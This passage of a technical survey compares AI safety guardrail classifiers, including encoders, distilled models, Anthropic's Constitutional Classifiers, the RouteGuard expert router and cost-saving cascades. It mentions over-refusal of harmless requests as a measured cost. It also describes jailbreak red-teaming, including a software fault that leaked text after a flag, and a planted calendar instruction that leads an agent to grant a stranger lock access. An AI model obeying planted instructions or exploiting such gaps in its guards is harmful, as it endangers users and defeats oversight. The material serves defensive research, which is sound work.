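GLiGuard reads a list of tasks and their labels, with a special marker before each label, followed by the text to judge. The tasks are to decide whether a prompt or an answer is safe, whether an answer is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm the text involves, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies a prompt uses. The encoder computes a set of numbers at each marker that reflects the label, the other labels and the text. A small network turns those numbers into one score per label. For tasks where several labels can apply, GLiGuard assigns every label that scores 0.5 or more.

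A few fixed rules then combine the results. For example, if the safety task returns "safe" but the harm task finds a harm category, the final verdict is "unsafe". Zaratiana and colleagues tested what each extra check contributes on five sets of prompts:

| Checks that can trigger "unsafe" | Average F1 | SimpleSafetyTests | OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 87.0 | 93.4 | 73.0 |
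| Safety and harm category | 87.7 | 97.7 | 69.0 |
| Safety, harm category and jailbreak | 87.3 | 98.7 | 66.9 |

SimpleSafetyTests contains only plainly harmful prompts, so every additional check helps there. But the additional checks raise false alarms on the many borderline prompts in OpenAI's set. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the middle option.

With that option, GLiGuard averages 87.7 on prompts, one point below the largest Qwen3Guard model. But the Qwen3Guard scores in this comparison match its strict mode only. With loose mode on OpenAI's set, Qwen3Guard's average would be 91.2 and the gap 3.5 points. On XSTest, where many harmless items contain alarming words, GLiGuard scores only 74.3 for answers, against 92.1 for Qwen3Guard. Zaratiana and colleagues say they still need to reduce GLiGuard's sensitivity to such words.

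Measurements of GLiGuard's speed advantage over Qwen3Guard differ. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard takes 26 milliseconds for a text of 64 tokens, against 426 for Qwen3Guard, and 73 against 486 for 1,024 tokens. Stepanov and Smechov, who make the competing encoder Opir, also timed both models at 1,024 tokens and got 29 milliseconds for GLiGuard and 91 for Qwen3Guard. In their test, Qwen3Guard processed more texts per second, 65 against 43. They ran it with vLLM, software for serving language models efficiently, which may explain much of the difference. An operator should time both models on their own servers before choosing an encoder for its speed.

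Opir works in a similar way, but its encoder processes the text and labels together and then produces a separate embedding for the text and for each label. A scoring function measures how well each label fits the text. The two main models handle safety, toxicity, jailbreaks and harm categories, while two smaller ones, with fewer than 100 million parameters, only separate safe from unsafe text.

On the twelve safety tests mentioned earlier, the largest Opir model scores almost as well as an NVIDIA guard with 8 billion parameters. The Opir model does best on the tests related to its training data, which Stepanov and Smechov took partly from the training sets of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard. Without the four Aegis and WildGuard tests, it averages 0.76, against 0.79 for NVIDIA's model. The smallest Opir model is the fastest, at about 9 milliseconds, but averages only 0.62. Stepanov and Smechov write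 that all four Opir models are at least ten times faster than NVIDIA's, but their own timings show this only for the smallest, and the largest is about four times faster.

Changing a category can be as easy as supplying a new label, because Opir accepts labels that were not in its training data. Adding an exception is harder, because the model learned to match short descriptions such as "fraud", and "fraud, unless the message carries a training label" is a rule. The scam-training company would probably have to train the encoder on examples, which takes little compute for a model this small. Opir's training code includes an option that limits changes to the parameters that matter most for what it has already learned, so that new rules don't overwrite old ones.

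### Distilling a guard for ordinary processors

Large guards need a graphics processor because they can take seconds per request on an ordinary processor (a CPU). This rules them out for a company that has to keep its data on its own modest machines. Such a company can instead use a small guard trained by distillation, in which a large model labels examples and a small model learns to reproduce the labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), the paper with the seven-category list described earlier, gives a full recipe.

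They compared several guards as possible teachers and picked Llama Guard 3, which had the highest macro F1 and the fewest false alarms on harmless prompts. It labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They corrected some labels using the rule that a prompt from a collection of only harmful requests could not count as safe. They then trained a range of small models, from simple word-based classifiers to encoders and small generative models. Each category has its own score and threshold, so an operator can, for example, make the classifier stricter about self-harm without retraining it.

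The encoder needs about 24 milliseconds per request on a CPU. Of the 600 harmless prompts in the test, the smallest generative model wrongly flagged 3.8% and its teacher 4.8%, a difference of six prompts that could easily be chance. The 24-millisecond latency and the 3.8% false-positive rate come from different models, so neither model should be expected to achieve both. The small models did about as well as their teacher on adversarial prompts but worse on plainly worded ones.

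A distilled model also inherits its teacher's mistakes, and this teacher's macro F1 was only 0.517. The test set therefore needs labels from another source, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues used one. Of the training choices they tested, only giving more weight to rare categories made a decisive difference.

They also tracked which datasets allow commercial use. They trained one version on the prompts from those datasets, about 75,000 in all, and another on the same prompts plus 22,000 from datasets that don't allow it. A company can use only the first version in a product. Because nothing else differs between the two, comparing them shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving out the restricted data.

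To add the scam-training exception, the company would have to retrain the classifier on labels that mark the permitted messages as allowed. Llama Guard 3 would label them as fraud again, so the company would have to correct those labels itself or use a policy-conditioned classifier as the teacher.

### Training from a written constitution

Any design that needs retraining for a new rule needs examples of that rule, and few may exist for rare or dangerous subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates these examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. To limit false refusals, the developers use the harmless list to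 generate permitted examples close to the forbidden ones.

Training goes through these steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each rule on both lists, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
2. The developers vary the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
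3. A language model invents further attacks, which join the training data.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, and train one classifier for inputs and one for outputs.
5. They set a threshold for the output classifier's score. When an answer crosses it, the system stops the answer.

The output classifier gives a score at each token, as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard does, but it learns something different. Qwen3Guard learns to recognise the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. Anthropic's classifier learns to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. Its developers therefore don't have to mark where the harm starts. In the version that worked better for them, the score at any point is the highest so far:

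score after token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of harm after the first token, and so on. The score can never fall, which fits a system that can't resume an answer it has stopped.

Anthropic tested an early version with 405 invited participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a domain. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten of the test's forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which a team testing only its classifier would miss. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

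The early version refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then trained new classifiers with a constitution for chemical weapons. In automated tests, the system with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The long human test was done on the early version, so it doesn't show how well the new classifiers would hold up against determined people. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers++ is mainly designed to reduce the extra computation.

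Anthropic has not released these classifiers. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0* is an open counterpart, with downloadable models of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Its developers generated about 1.26 million examples from a constitution of 29 harmful policies and 17 harmless ones. Besides the harmless counterparts described earlier, the examples include ordinary requests, which keep the model from flagging everyday conversation. The developers also wrote safe and unsafe examples in all 46 languages so the model would not treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of an attack.

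HaloGuard's smaller model averages an F1 of 90.9 on the same seven prompt tests as Qwen3Guard, and its larger model averages 92.0. The extra size mostly reduces false alarms, which fall to 3.5%. The developers reviewed the remaining misses and concluded that most were errors in the tests' labels, but this needs independent confirmation. HaloGuard checks only prompts, so it has no equivalent of Anthropic's output classifier. Its scores also come from fixed test sets, and attacks are harder to catch when people adapt them.

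A constitution makes it fairly simple to train a classifier on the scam-training exception. The company writes "messages that impersonate a bank to obtain passwords" on the harmful list and "sample scam messages that carry a visible training label" on the harmless one, generates examples of both, and retrains the classifier. These examples can train any design that learns from labelled data, including a small encoder.

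### Matching a design to a constraint

Most of the figures above come from developers testing their own models. The exceptions are Stepanov and Smechov's timings of two competing models, GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard, and Sai and colleagues' measurements of GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3, which they wanted to improve on. Such tests can differ considerably. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot answers, Zaratiana and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for GLiGuard, while Stepanov and Smechov measured 74.8. The table below is therefore only a guide to which design to try first. An operator can also combine several classifiers, as Mo and colleagues do in RouteGuard.

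| Main constraint | Design to try first | What a new rule requires | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules change often or differ between customers | Policy-conditioned classifier | Editing the policy and retesting | None on changed rules |
| Many languages, one stable policy | Fine-tuned generative guard, such as Qwen3Guard | New examples and retraining; strict or loose mode needs neither | Developers' own |
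| Streamed answers | Token-by-token classifier | New examples and retraining | Developers' own (Qwen and Anthropic) |
| Reviewers need to see reasons, and delay matters little | Guard with written reasoning | New examples with reasoning, or an edited policy if the guard reads one | Sai and colleagues, for GuardReasoner |
| Ambiguous requests and limited time | CoLaGuard | New examples with reasoning and staged retraining | Developers' own |
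| Heavy traffic and very little time | Small encoder, such as GLiGuard or Opir | A new label for a category; retraining for an exception | Developers' own, and a competitor's for GLiGuard |
| No graphics processor | Distilled classifier | Corrected labels and retraining | Developers' own |
| A severe risk with few real examples | Input and output classifiers trained from a constitution | A new line in the constitution, new generated examples and retraining | Anthropic's own, with outside testers for the early version |

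## Dividing threats among specialised classifiers

An operator can train any of these designs on the whole taxonomy, or train several copies, each on a group of related harms. In May 2026, Mo and colleagues used RouteGuard, the router and five experts mentioned earlier, to make the most detailed case for dividing the work. They designed it to avoid task interference, in which learning to recognise one kind of harm makes a model worse at recognising another. They also built GuardZoo, a benchmark that tests guardrail models on very different harms.

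### How one category can interfere with another

An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks an agent-safety rule, even though the deletion isn't hateful or violent and wouldn't normally count as a cyberattack. In chat data, a conversation about deleting emails is nearly always harmless. A guardrail model trained on both chat and agent data has to judge similar words differently, depending on who is acting and what the user has authorised.

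Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. For each category, the gradient is the direction that increases the error fastest, so a training step moves the opposite way. *TinyR1-32B-Preview* (2025), which concerns models trained on maths, code and science together, gives the usual condition for a conflict between two tasks:

g₁ · g₂ < 0

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients (2, 1) for agent safety and (−1, 1) for hate speech. Their dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so a small step that lowers the error using only the agent-safety gradient slightly raises the hate-speech error. Training on both categories adds the gradients, giving (1, 2). A small step of size s against that sum lowers the agent-safety error by about 4s and the hate-speech error by about s. Two separate models, each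 stepping against its own gradient, would lower them by about 5s and 2s.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. *PiKE* (2025) found such conflicts common in small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where the gradients of different tasks mostly point the same way or at right angles. Guardrail models are small by current standards, so conflicts could be either common or rare in them. Mo and colleagues infer interference from test scores instead of measuring gradients, and this approach needs a benchmark that covers many harms at once.

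### GuardZoo

GuardZoo contains 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, about half of them unsafe. The two largest sources, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, supply half the conversations. Three smaller ones (PolicyGuard Bench, ASSE-Bench and R-Judge) supply about 2,600 and add records of agents at work. Mo and colleagues first merged the sources' overlapping categories into 19, then combined those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15.

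Every conversation was relabelled under the new list. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each judged whether the conversation was safe and, if not, which categories applied. If all three agreed on both, their label was used. They agreed on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators labelled the other 12,327.

Models alone decided 62% of the labels in the benchmark, which Mo and colleagues call human-annotated. People concentrated on the difficult cases, which is a sensible use of their time, but if all three models make the same mistake, it goes straight into the benchmark. The annotators came from a professional team of 20 to 30 people who had to pass an exam, and auditors sampled their work daily. Mo and colleagues give no figure for how often annotators agreed with each other.

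Of the unsafe conversations, 35.17% violate more than one category, which is a problem for any scheme that sends each input to a single specialised classifier. The categories also differ greatly in size. Hate speech is the only violation in 2,259 conversations, and child abuse is the only violation in 70.

### Routing a conversation to the experts

Each of RouteGuard's experts is a fine-tuned copy of the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters. They divide the categories as follows:

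| Expert | Categories |
|---|---|
| Agent safety | Agent safety |
| Cybersecurity | Cyberattack; copyright violations; sensitive information about organisations and governments |
| Physical harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crisis; animal abuse; child abuse |
| Non-violent misconduct | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
| Social risks | Hate speech, discrimination and harassment; controversial topics and politics; misinformation; sexual content |

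The published list covers only 14 of the 15 categories. It omits terrorism and organised crime, probably by oversight, so anyone who rebuilds the system has to decide where that category goes.

Call the set of categories that a conversation x truly violates V*, and the categories that belong to expert i Dᵢ. Each expert learns to output only the violations in its own domain:

target for expert i = V* ∩ Dᵢ, or "none" if that set is empty

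An expert should therefore return "none" for harmless conversations and for harmful ones that another expert covers. For example, the cybersecurity expert should not flag hate speech.

The router is another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model. It reads the conversation first and writes a list of the experts that should see it, such as "agent, cyber". Its training target is the set of experts with at least one violation to find:

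R*(x) = { i : V* ∩ Dᵢ is not empty }

For a harmless conversation this set is empty, and the router learns to write an empty list. Mo and colleagues call this the null route. The conversation then skips the experts altogether and passes as safe. Otherwise, the chosen experts judge it independently, and the system reports every category that any of them found:

V(x) = union of Eᵢ(x) over all i in R(x)

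Here R(x) is the list the router outputs, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. If every chosen expert outputs "none", the verdict is "safe".

In one of the benchmark's examples, taken from R-Judge, a user asks an assistant to fetch the details of a doctor's appointment from a calendar. Someone has planted an instruction in the calendar entry to give a third person permanent access to the smart lock on the user's front door. The assistant follows the instruction and calls the tool that grants access.

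GuardZoo labels this conversation with three categories. The conversation is an agent-safety violation because the assistant treated text from a tool as a command, a cyberattack because the assistant gave someone lasting access to a lock, and non-violent unethical behaviour because the user never agreed. A correct router would write "agent, cyber, non-violent". Each of the three experts should then return its one label, and the union of their outputs contains all three.

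If the router writes only "agent", the system still blocks the conversation but reports only one of the three categories. That matters if, for example, the operator's security team receives only alerts labelled cyberattack. If the router writes only "social", the social expert should correctly find nothing in its own domain, and the conversation passes as safe. The same happens if the router writes an empty list.

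Two of the experts each cover a single category. When the router sends a conversation to one of them, it has already selected the violation category, and the expert can only confirm or reject that classification.

### The recall limit

An expert can't flag a conversation that it never receives. Suppose the router sends 95% of harmful conversations to an expert that covers them, and the experts flag 90% of what they receive:

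system recall = router recall × expert recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Of 1,000 harmful conversations, the router loses 50 and the experts miss another 95, so 145 get through. Better experts can't raise the system's recall above 0.95. To match a single classifier with a recall of 0.88, the experts behind this router would need a recall of about 0.93.

The calculation uses the experts' recall on the conversations they receive. An operator who instead tests the experts separately, on all harmful conversations, will get a different figure, and the system's recall will then depend on how much the experts' errors overlap with the router's. System recall stays at 0.90 if the experts would also have missed the 50 conversations the router lost, and falls to 0.85 if they would have caught all 50. Conversations that are hard for the router are probably hard for the experts too, so the true figure should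 lie between these two. The system also has more than one chance to block a conversation that involves several domains, because one correct expert is enough.

In return, the router limits the false flags that add up when several classifiers check the same conversation. With union aggregation, a false flag from one expert is enough to block a harmless conversation. The router prevents most of these false flags if it sends nine in ten harmless conversations down the null route.

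When detectors all look for the same thing, majority voting is the usual way to reduce false flags. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for instructions planted in web pages, notes that counting any single flag risks more false positives, while requiring a majority lowers coverage. Majority voting would not work for RouteGuard's experts, because a conversation that violates only cybersecurity rules should get one flag and four answers of "none".

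Mo and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, running all five experts on every input without a router. The five together have 3 billion parameters, fewer than the 4-billion or 8-billion routers that gave the best results, so this would probably take less computation than either router alone. It would also remove the router's limit on recall. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of RouteGuard's performance comes from the router's choice of expert and how much from the router acting as a second safety check.

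### How RouteGuard compares with a single model

Mo and colleagues held out two of the nine sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, and trained on 80% of the rest. They fine-tuned the single models on the same data as RouteGuard. The table shows the main results in percent. The "8B" in "RouteGuard-8B" is the size of its router.

| Test data | System | Safe/unsafe accuracy | F1, safe/unsafe | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
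|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.99 | 91.26 | 70.54 | 71.84 |
| Familiar sources | RouteGuard-8B | 89.19 | 91.48 | 70.99 | 72.21 |
| Held-out sources | Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.45 | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| Held-out sources | Llama Guard 3 | 84.77 | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| Held-out sources | RouteGuard-8B | 87.09 | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

On familiar sources, the two systems are practically equal, differing by about ten conversations in a test set of about 5,160. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard is more accurate than the larger one, at 89.17%, and classifies one fewer conversation correctly than RouteGuard.

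The macro F1 gap of 0.45 points is no more reliable. Each of the 15 categories contributes one fifteenth of the average, so a change of about seven points in a single category would account for the whole gap. In a category as rare as child abuse, classifying a few examples differently could produce such a change. Mo and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor repeated training runs, so readers cannot tell whether the gap would reappear if the training were repeated.

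The difference is larger on the held-out sources. RouteGuard's micro F1 is almost seven points above Llama Guard 3's and 30 points above that of Qwen3Guard-8B, the base model for its router. This is the best evidence for the design. Dividing the task helped the same base model perform better on unfamiliar data, perhaps because a router has to learn five broad domains instead of fifteen labels. But Llama Guard 3, also a single model, avoided most of Qwen3Guard's drop in performance.

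Naming a threat's category correctly is a separate task from detecting harm. RouteGuard and Llama Guard 3 have nearly equal safe/unsafe F1 scores, and RouteGuard has higher accuracy, but it catches fewer unsafe conversations. The published accuracy and F1 imply that, among the 6,663 held-out conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught about 990 unsafe ones and RouteGuard-8B about 850, while RouteGuard raised about 300 fewer false alarms. An operator who mainly wants to stop harm might prefer Llama Guard 3 here. We would expect both differences if the router drops some harmful traffic along with the harmless, though a different threshold could also cause them.

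The results by domain explain more than the averages. These are macro F1 scores, in percent, for the small experts that RouteGuard uses and for single models of two sizes:

| Domain | Expert, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 82.80 |
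| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 74.23 |

The agent-safety expert beats a single model more than ten times its size by eleven points. The cybersecurity expert has a smaller lead, and the physical-harm expert only matches the large single model. On social risks, the large single model leads by more than three points, and a bigger expert doesn't close the gap, since an 8-billion-parameter social expert scores only 71.82. The social result suggests that some categories gain from being learned alongside others, because if task interference affected every domain, each expert should do better than a single model of the same size.

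Even the agent-safety result may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Mo and colleagues compute their category scores only on conversations that are truly unsafe. Agent records look very different from chats because they are full of tool calls and returned data, so an expert could score well by flagging every agent record, with no penalty for flagging safe ones. The expert did see safe examples in training, so it may well have learned more than the format. Its false-positive rate on harmless agent records would show whether it did, but Mo and colleagues don't report that rate, and the held-out sources contain no agent records.

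### What the router has to be

RouteGuard's experts are small, but it needs a good router. With the 0.6-billion-parameter router, its accuracy on familiar sources is 86.28%, below the 87.41% of a single model of that size, although it identifies categories better. Mo and colleagues also tried four older kinds of router with the same experts, including one that copies the routes of the most similar training conversations. Macro F1 with these routers ranged from 48.55% to 58.96%, compared with 70.99% for the best generative router.

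RouteGuard therefore does not clearly use fewer resources than a single large model. Every input passes through the router, which can have 13 times as many parameters as any one expert. RouteGuard-8B keeps about 11 billion parameters in memory, and the smart-lock conversation would run through almost 10 billion of them. Mo and colleagues do not report latency measurements, so an operator would have to time the system, including the wait for the router to finish before any expert can start.

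The RouteGuard paper tests whether dividing the experts by domain makes a difference by comparing RouteGuard with a system of five generalist experts, which all cover every category and differ only in their training seed. The generalist system's router is trained to pick the group of experts whose combined answer comes closest to the true labels, found by trying every possible group of a given size, such as all ten pairs. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, the version that consults two generalists has a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. With a 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard scores higher, while the generalist system hardly improves.

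The generalists may do well behind a weak router because each of them can judge every input, so a routing mistake does little harm. But the comparison favours RouteGuard, because models that differ only by random seed make different mistakes largely by chance, and even an excellent router can learn little about which of them to consult.

### Adding a new threat

A more practical potential benefit of RouteGuard is that a team can cover a new kind of harm without retraining everything. Mo and colleagues tested this by introducing the five domains one at a time, starting with agent safety. For each new domain, they trained one new expert, left the existing experts unchanged, and updated the router with a 20% sample of the data from all available domains. For comparison, they fine-tuned single models on the domains in turn. The single models got worse at naming categories as the domains accumulated,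 a problem called catastrophic forgetting, while RouteGuard kept most of its performance.

The comparison was uneven, however, because RouteGuard's router saw old examples at every stage, while the single models trained only on the new domain. Mixing old examples into new training data is a standard way to prevent forgetting, so a fair test would have given the single models the same 20%. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this sample. The update also retrains the router, the largest part of the system, and any change to it can misdirect conversations that it used to handle correctly. The whole system therefore needs new tests, even though the old experts don't.

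There is good evidence that a single model can keep up with new threats if its developers retrain it on all their data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Whenever the guardrail misses a new kind of threat, an automated pipeline generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Sangfor then trains a new guardrail from the base model on all the data kept so far. The training takes about six hours on eight H100 processors, and the whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

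Over six rounds, the pipeline added detection of three jailbreak techniques and three harm categories, including gambling and false claims about physical safety. The guardrail's F1 on the first threat was 96.65% when it learned that threat and 96.24% five rounds later. Over the whole period, scores rose on five of six general benchmarks and fell by a quarter of a point on the other. The pipeline handled 14 of the 15 threats that came up between April and June. The remaining one was an attack in a little-used language, which the models that write the training data handle poorly. The pipeline failed on it twice and passed it to human engineers. These are Sangfor's own results, mostly on its own customers' traffic.

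The pipeline filters the new examples by running the current guardrail eight times on each one. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, along with a share of the easy ones. Training on the hard examples alone lowered F1 by eight to nine points in the two rounds where Ming and colleagues tested it, because most of those examples have the same verdict and the guardrail becomes biased towards it.

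A team first has to notice a new harm, whichever architecture it uses. Sangfor's analysts hear about most gaps from customers, but the pipeline also looks for unfamiliar subjects. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures its distance from the ten most similar training conversations:

novelty(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training conversations

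The pipeline sets aside conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data and groups them by subject. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, an analyst decides whether it represents a new harm or just a new topic. Ming and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that adapts only when inputs look abnormal. The earlier method never adapted to two of the new harm categories, because a false claim in plain prose looks like any other text.

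Adding a specialist is even quicker when the specialist is small. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) built BAGEL from nine 86-million-parameter classifiers, each trained on a different dataset of malicious prompts. When they added a tenth, trained on a new dataset, and retrained their small router, F1 on that dataset's test prompts rose from 0.70 to 0.92. A team can train both the new classifier and the router on modest hardware.

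BAGEL also guards against its router's mistakes. The router picks the classifier that seems best suited to a prompt, and the system adds a few others at random. Each classifier learned on its own data, so a score of 0.6 may mean something different from one to the next. Hassan and colleagues therefore find each classifier's best threshold τ on data it hasn't trained on, and shift its scores before averaging them:

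adjusted score = p − τ + 0.5

BAGEL flags a prompt if the average is above 0.5. On unfamiliar data, the router's choice alone gave an F1 of 0.747, and adding two randomly chosen classifiers raised it to 0.772. Averaging all nine gave 0.764, so the router adds little or nothing on such data. Even 0.772 is a poor score, because flagging every prompt in this test set would score 0.886. BAGEL also wrongly flagged 29% of harmless prompts, though many of those were written to look like attacks. That rate is too high for most products, so BAGEL is more useful as evidence about routing than as a guardrail to copy.

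### Other ways to divide or combine the work

Averaging several models that all do the same job has produced small gains. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, combined the scores of general language models prompted to detect attacks. They tested 929 prompts, and the harmless ones came from the Singapore government's chatbots. Some pairs did slightly better than a single model, but adding more models often made the results worse. The government uses a single model in production. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports a little more success from combining probes attached to different language models. The best combination averaged an F1 of 87.7%, against 86.7% for the best single probe, but required about twice the computation.

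An older method, from *AEGIS* (2024), picks one of several safety models at random for each item and adjusts the odds over time to favour those that make fewer mistakes. *SafeRoute* (2025) also trains a router, but its router sends difficult inputs to a larger guardrail model regardless of the kind of threat.

Fixed rules can sometimes replace a learned router. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for agents, each expert specifies which kinds of event it applies to, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call, and all the applicable experts run in parallel. The application already has the event's type, so it doesn't need a classifier to predict it. The experts all use one general language model, each with a different prompt.

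*RePolicy* (2026) keeps one guardrail model and divides the rules. The model first receives a short description of each policy in a library, then requests the full text of up to five that seem to apply and judges the agent's actions against them. This removes the need to train an expert for each domain, but a version of the recall limit remains because the model can't apply a policy it didn't request.

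Developers can also train specialists separately and merge them into one model. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that estimates which datasets conflict, trains a copy of the model on each group of datasets, and merges the copies' parameters once at the end. The method is meant for general instruction tuning, so its benefit for a safety classifier is an open question. But *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) did merge guardrail models, and the average score on four tests rose from 88.54 to 89.52.

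That work also contains the most direct evidence against specialists. Its single model, trained on several policies at once, consistently outperformed models trained on one policy each. The single model also had an extra stage of pretraining on guardrail data, which its developers think explains part of its lead, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation either. Still, the result contradicts the idea that task interference is unavoidable.

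### When one model is the better choice

A single model is the better starting point for an operator who only needs to block or allow. For that decision, RouteGuard's advantage on familiar data is one to ten conversations in five thousand, and on unfamiliar data it caught less harm than the best single model. A single model is also the better starting point for an operator whose categories are mostly social, such as a forum operator concerned with harassment, sexual content and political misinformation. Avoiding retraining saves little time if it takes a day, as it does at Sangfor.

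Specialised classifiers are more attractive when the response depends on the type of threat, such as when threats of self-harm go to a support team and malware goes to security. They also suit organisations where different teams own different rules, since one team can replace its classifier without changing another's. They can also help a company that can't retrain its old classifier on everything because it no longer has the original training data.

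An operator can find out with a fairly small experiment. Train one model on all the categories, find the domain where it does worst, and train a single expert for that domain on the same data. Then compare the two at the same false-positive rate. If a router is to decide what the expert sees, the expert has to win by enough to cover the router's losses:

router recall × expert recall > single model's recall

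Agent traffic is the most promising place to try a specialised classifier, and it is where Mo and colleagues found by far the largest gain. The application can send every agent record to the agent expert by a fixed rule, as *MAS-Guard* does, so no record is misrouted. Ordinary chat traffic can stay with one model.

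## Keeping cost and delay down

Changes that lower a guardrail's computing cost can increase the delay it adds, and vice versa. If three classifiers run at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest, but the operator pays for all three. The operator pays less if a cheap classifier runs first and passes only suspicious items to an expensive one, but anyone whose message looks suspicious then waits for both.

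### Where users have to wait

An input check that runs at the same time as the protected model adds delay only if it takes longer than the model needs to produce its first words. Suppose the model needs 0.5 seconds and the check needs 0.3 (the numbers are invented). If the application runs the check first, the user waits 0.8 seconds. If it starts both at once and holds back the first words until the check finishes, the user waits 0.5 seconds, the same as without a check. GuardReasoner, which took about 4.4 seconds per query in Sai and colleagues' test, would still add almost four seconds. Starting both at once also wastes the computing spent on answers to blocked prompts, but the waste is small if the guard flags one prompt in a thousand.

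Output checks involve a harder choice between reading the whole answer at once and reading it in batches. Suppose the same model writes a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, and the guard needs 0.3 seconds to read the whole answer or 0.1 seconds to read a batch of 50 tokens.

| Method | Added wait for the first words | Text shown before its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer, then check it | 10.3 seconds | None |
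| Hold and check batches of 50 tokens | 1.1 seconds | None |
| Show text at once and check batches behind it | None | Up to 55 tokens |
| Show text at once and check the whole answer at the end | None | All 500 tokens |

Checking output in batches after the text has been shown is reasonable for long technical instructions, which are of little use if they stop after a sentence or two. It is a poor choice for slurs or home addresses, because a few words are enough to cause the harm.

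OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to delay only suspicious answers. In the family's two more capable models, Sol and Terra, probes monitor the activations as the model writes. If the probes detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes the stream. OpenAI applies this method to higher-risk uses.

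The average delay of such a system is misleading. If a fast check takes 20 milliseconds, a slow one takes 400, and 5% of items need both, the average is 40 milliseconds, but one item in twenty waits 420. People who work on sensitive subjects trigger the slow check far more often than other users. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks that seem unrelated to security. An operator should therefore measure delay separately for the groups most likely to trigger the slow check.

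### What a cascade costs and catches

A cascade is the usual way to reduce computing cost. A cheap first stage reads everything and escalates a share p of it to an expensive second stage. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per item, then on average:

cost per item = c₁ + p × c₂

This is less than the cost of running the second stage on everything as long as c₁ is below (1 − p) × c₂.

The most detailed published example is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic rebuilt its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers to make them cheaper and harder to defeat. In one version, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, less than half as much as the second stage alone. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that total, which is the share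 Anthropic reports. Escalating less traffic could therefore save at most the remaining 23%, and any larger saving required a cheaper first stage.

The cascade catches a harmful item only if both stages flag it:

recall of the cascade = recall of the first stage × recall of the second stage on what it receives

If the first stage has a recall of 0.98 and the second has a recall of 0.92 on what it receives, their combined recall is 0.90. A router limits its experts in the same way, and the remedy is to set the first stage's threshold low. Anthropic set it low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data. This also flagged a tenth of ordinary traffic, which was acceptable because the first stage escalates what it flags rather than refusing it.

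If the second stage alone gives the final verdict, at the same threshold it would use without a first stage, the cascade can't refuse anything that the second stage would have passed. Adding the first stage therefore can't cause new false refusals, but it can't catch anything new either. To do better than the second stage alone, the cascade has to count the first stage's score towards the final verdict, as Anthropic's final system does.

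### Judging the answer together with the prompt

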